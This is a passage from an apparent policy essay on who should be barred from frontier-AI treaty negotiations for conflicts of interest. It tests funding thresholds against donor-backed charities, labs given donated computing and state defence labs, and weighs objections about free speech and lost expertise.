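The second case is a charity that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules and gets 60% of its income from a person with $20 billion of a developer's shares. A real example of this kind of overlap is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a major funder of AI safety work. The charity's donor counts as a covered company under clause 1, which makes the charity an affiliate even if it has criticised the developer. It could still comment and speak at hearings, but its staff could not join a delegation or help set the tests.

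This may seem harsh, since stricter rules might cost the donor money. But they might also hurt the developer's rivals more, and an outsider could not easily tell which outcome the donor expected. WHO's approach would test whether the donor influences the charity's decisions. That is fairer but harder to check, because a charity that needs another grant next year may avoid annoying its donor without being told to. A reasonable compromise would keep the 20% threshold but let the compliance office exempt a charity whose donor has no seat on its board and has committed the money for several years without conditions.

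Suppose a university laboratory receives $3 million a year in public grants, plus computing worth $1 million at market prices that a cloud company provides for free. The computing makes up 25% of the laboratory's income, so the laboratory is an affiliate. If the company valued the computing at what it cost to provide, say $400,000, the share would fall to about 12% and the laboratory would no longer count as an affiliate, so clause 1 specifies the market price. Excluding the laboratory could still be a mistake if few others can test frontier models. Companies could instead donate computing to a public pool, and a research council could choose who receives it. But the draft would treat the pool as an affiliate, because all its computing comes from companies. Clause 1 therefore needs an exception for public bodies that choose the recipients.

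The last case is a state-run laboratory that trains frontier models for a defence ministry. Clause 1 covers the laboratory, so its director cannot join the country's delegation. It is less clear whether the article should cover the ministry too. If it covered the whole ministry, governments would have to negotiate limits on a military technology without their defence officials, and few would agree. If it covered only the laboratory, the official who supervises the director could attend and argue for the same things. The best available wording would probably cover the laboratory and its direct supervisors. It would also cover the joint international laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, whose staff should not set the limits on their own work. A government safety institute that tests models but does not train them would fall outside the article.

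Even that wording would not stop a government from instructing its other delegates to defend the laboratory. Corporate Accountability's *The bedrock of global tobacco treaty (and global policy) progress?* (2022) reports that delegates from Guatemala and the Philippines seemed to act as proxies for the industry at the 2021 tobacco COP. Premise 6 is plausible for companies and the people they pay, because officials can identify them from employment and financial records. For charities and universities, any threshold will exclude some useful people and admit some dependent ones, though exemptions can reduce the damage. The premise is least convincing for state laboratories, because the interest that drafters want to exclude is the government's own.

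### Speech, campaigners and expertise

Companies could object that the article silences them, using an argument campaigners have made. At the climate talks in June 2026, a speaker for environmental groups said that freedom of expression includes giving and receiving information, which "requires presence in the rooms", according to Demand Climate Justice. If that is true for environmental groups, it seems true for companies too.

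The best reply to the free-speech objection is that the article restricts governments rather than speakers. A developer could still publish its views, advertise them and present them at a public hearing, as tobacco companies did at WHO in 2000. Freedom of speech does not normally include a right to help make the decision. In a 1984 case about college teachers in Minnesota, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen. Broadcasting the open sessions would also let companies follow the debate without attending.

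This reply works only if the article excludes people for their interests and not for their opinions. Someone with no industry money who thinks frontier AI needs no treaty should have the same access as a campaigner who wants a stricter one. The UNFCCC's declaration of support for the convention's aims is a poor model because sceptics have to decline it publicly or sign something they do not believe, while a lobbyist can sign it easily.

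A second complaint is that if companies leave, well-funded campaigners will lobby delegates unopposed. Some evidence for this comes from the tobacco negotiations, where small delegations relied on campaigners for legal advice. Open access does not produce equal access either. At the COP30 climate talks, 61% of the accredited outside organisations were headquartered in the group of Western European and other mostly rich states, according to the UNFCCC.

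Campaigners often do not profit from the rules they ask for, but their advice can still be wrong, and the charity in the second case shows that their donors may profit. It would be better to apply the funding disclosures to campaigners in full, whoever their donors are, which would mean widening clause 7. The treaty could also pay for independent lawyers and engineers to advise small delegations, so they would not have to depend on either side.

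People who want strong rules and people who want weak ones both worry about losing expertise. An engineer who must sell shares, disclose past funding and wait before returning to industry may never join a regulator. Clause 6 is meant to limit this by letting engineers start immediately and paying them during the six-month wait before they return to industry. If a regulator lost 30 engineers to covered companies each year and paid them at a rate of $300,000 a year, the waits would cost $4.5 million a year. Governments can also make it cheaper to sell shares, as the United States already does by letting officials postpone tax on their gains when ethics rules require a sale.

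These measures would not match what a developer can pay, so some good people would still refuse. A country would gain little from the exclusion rule if it could not recruit enough other people to judge the companies' data and advice.
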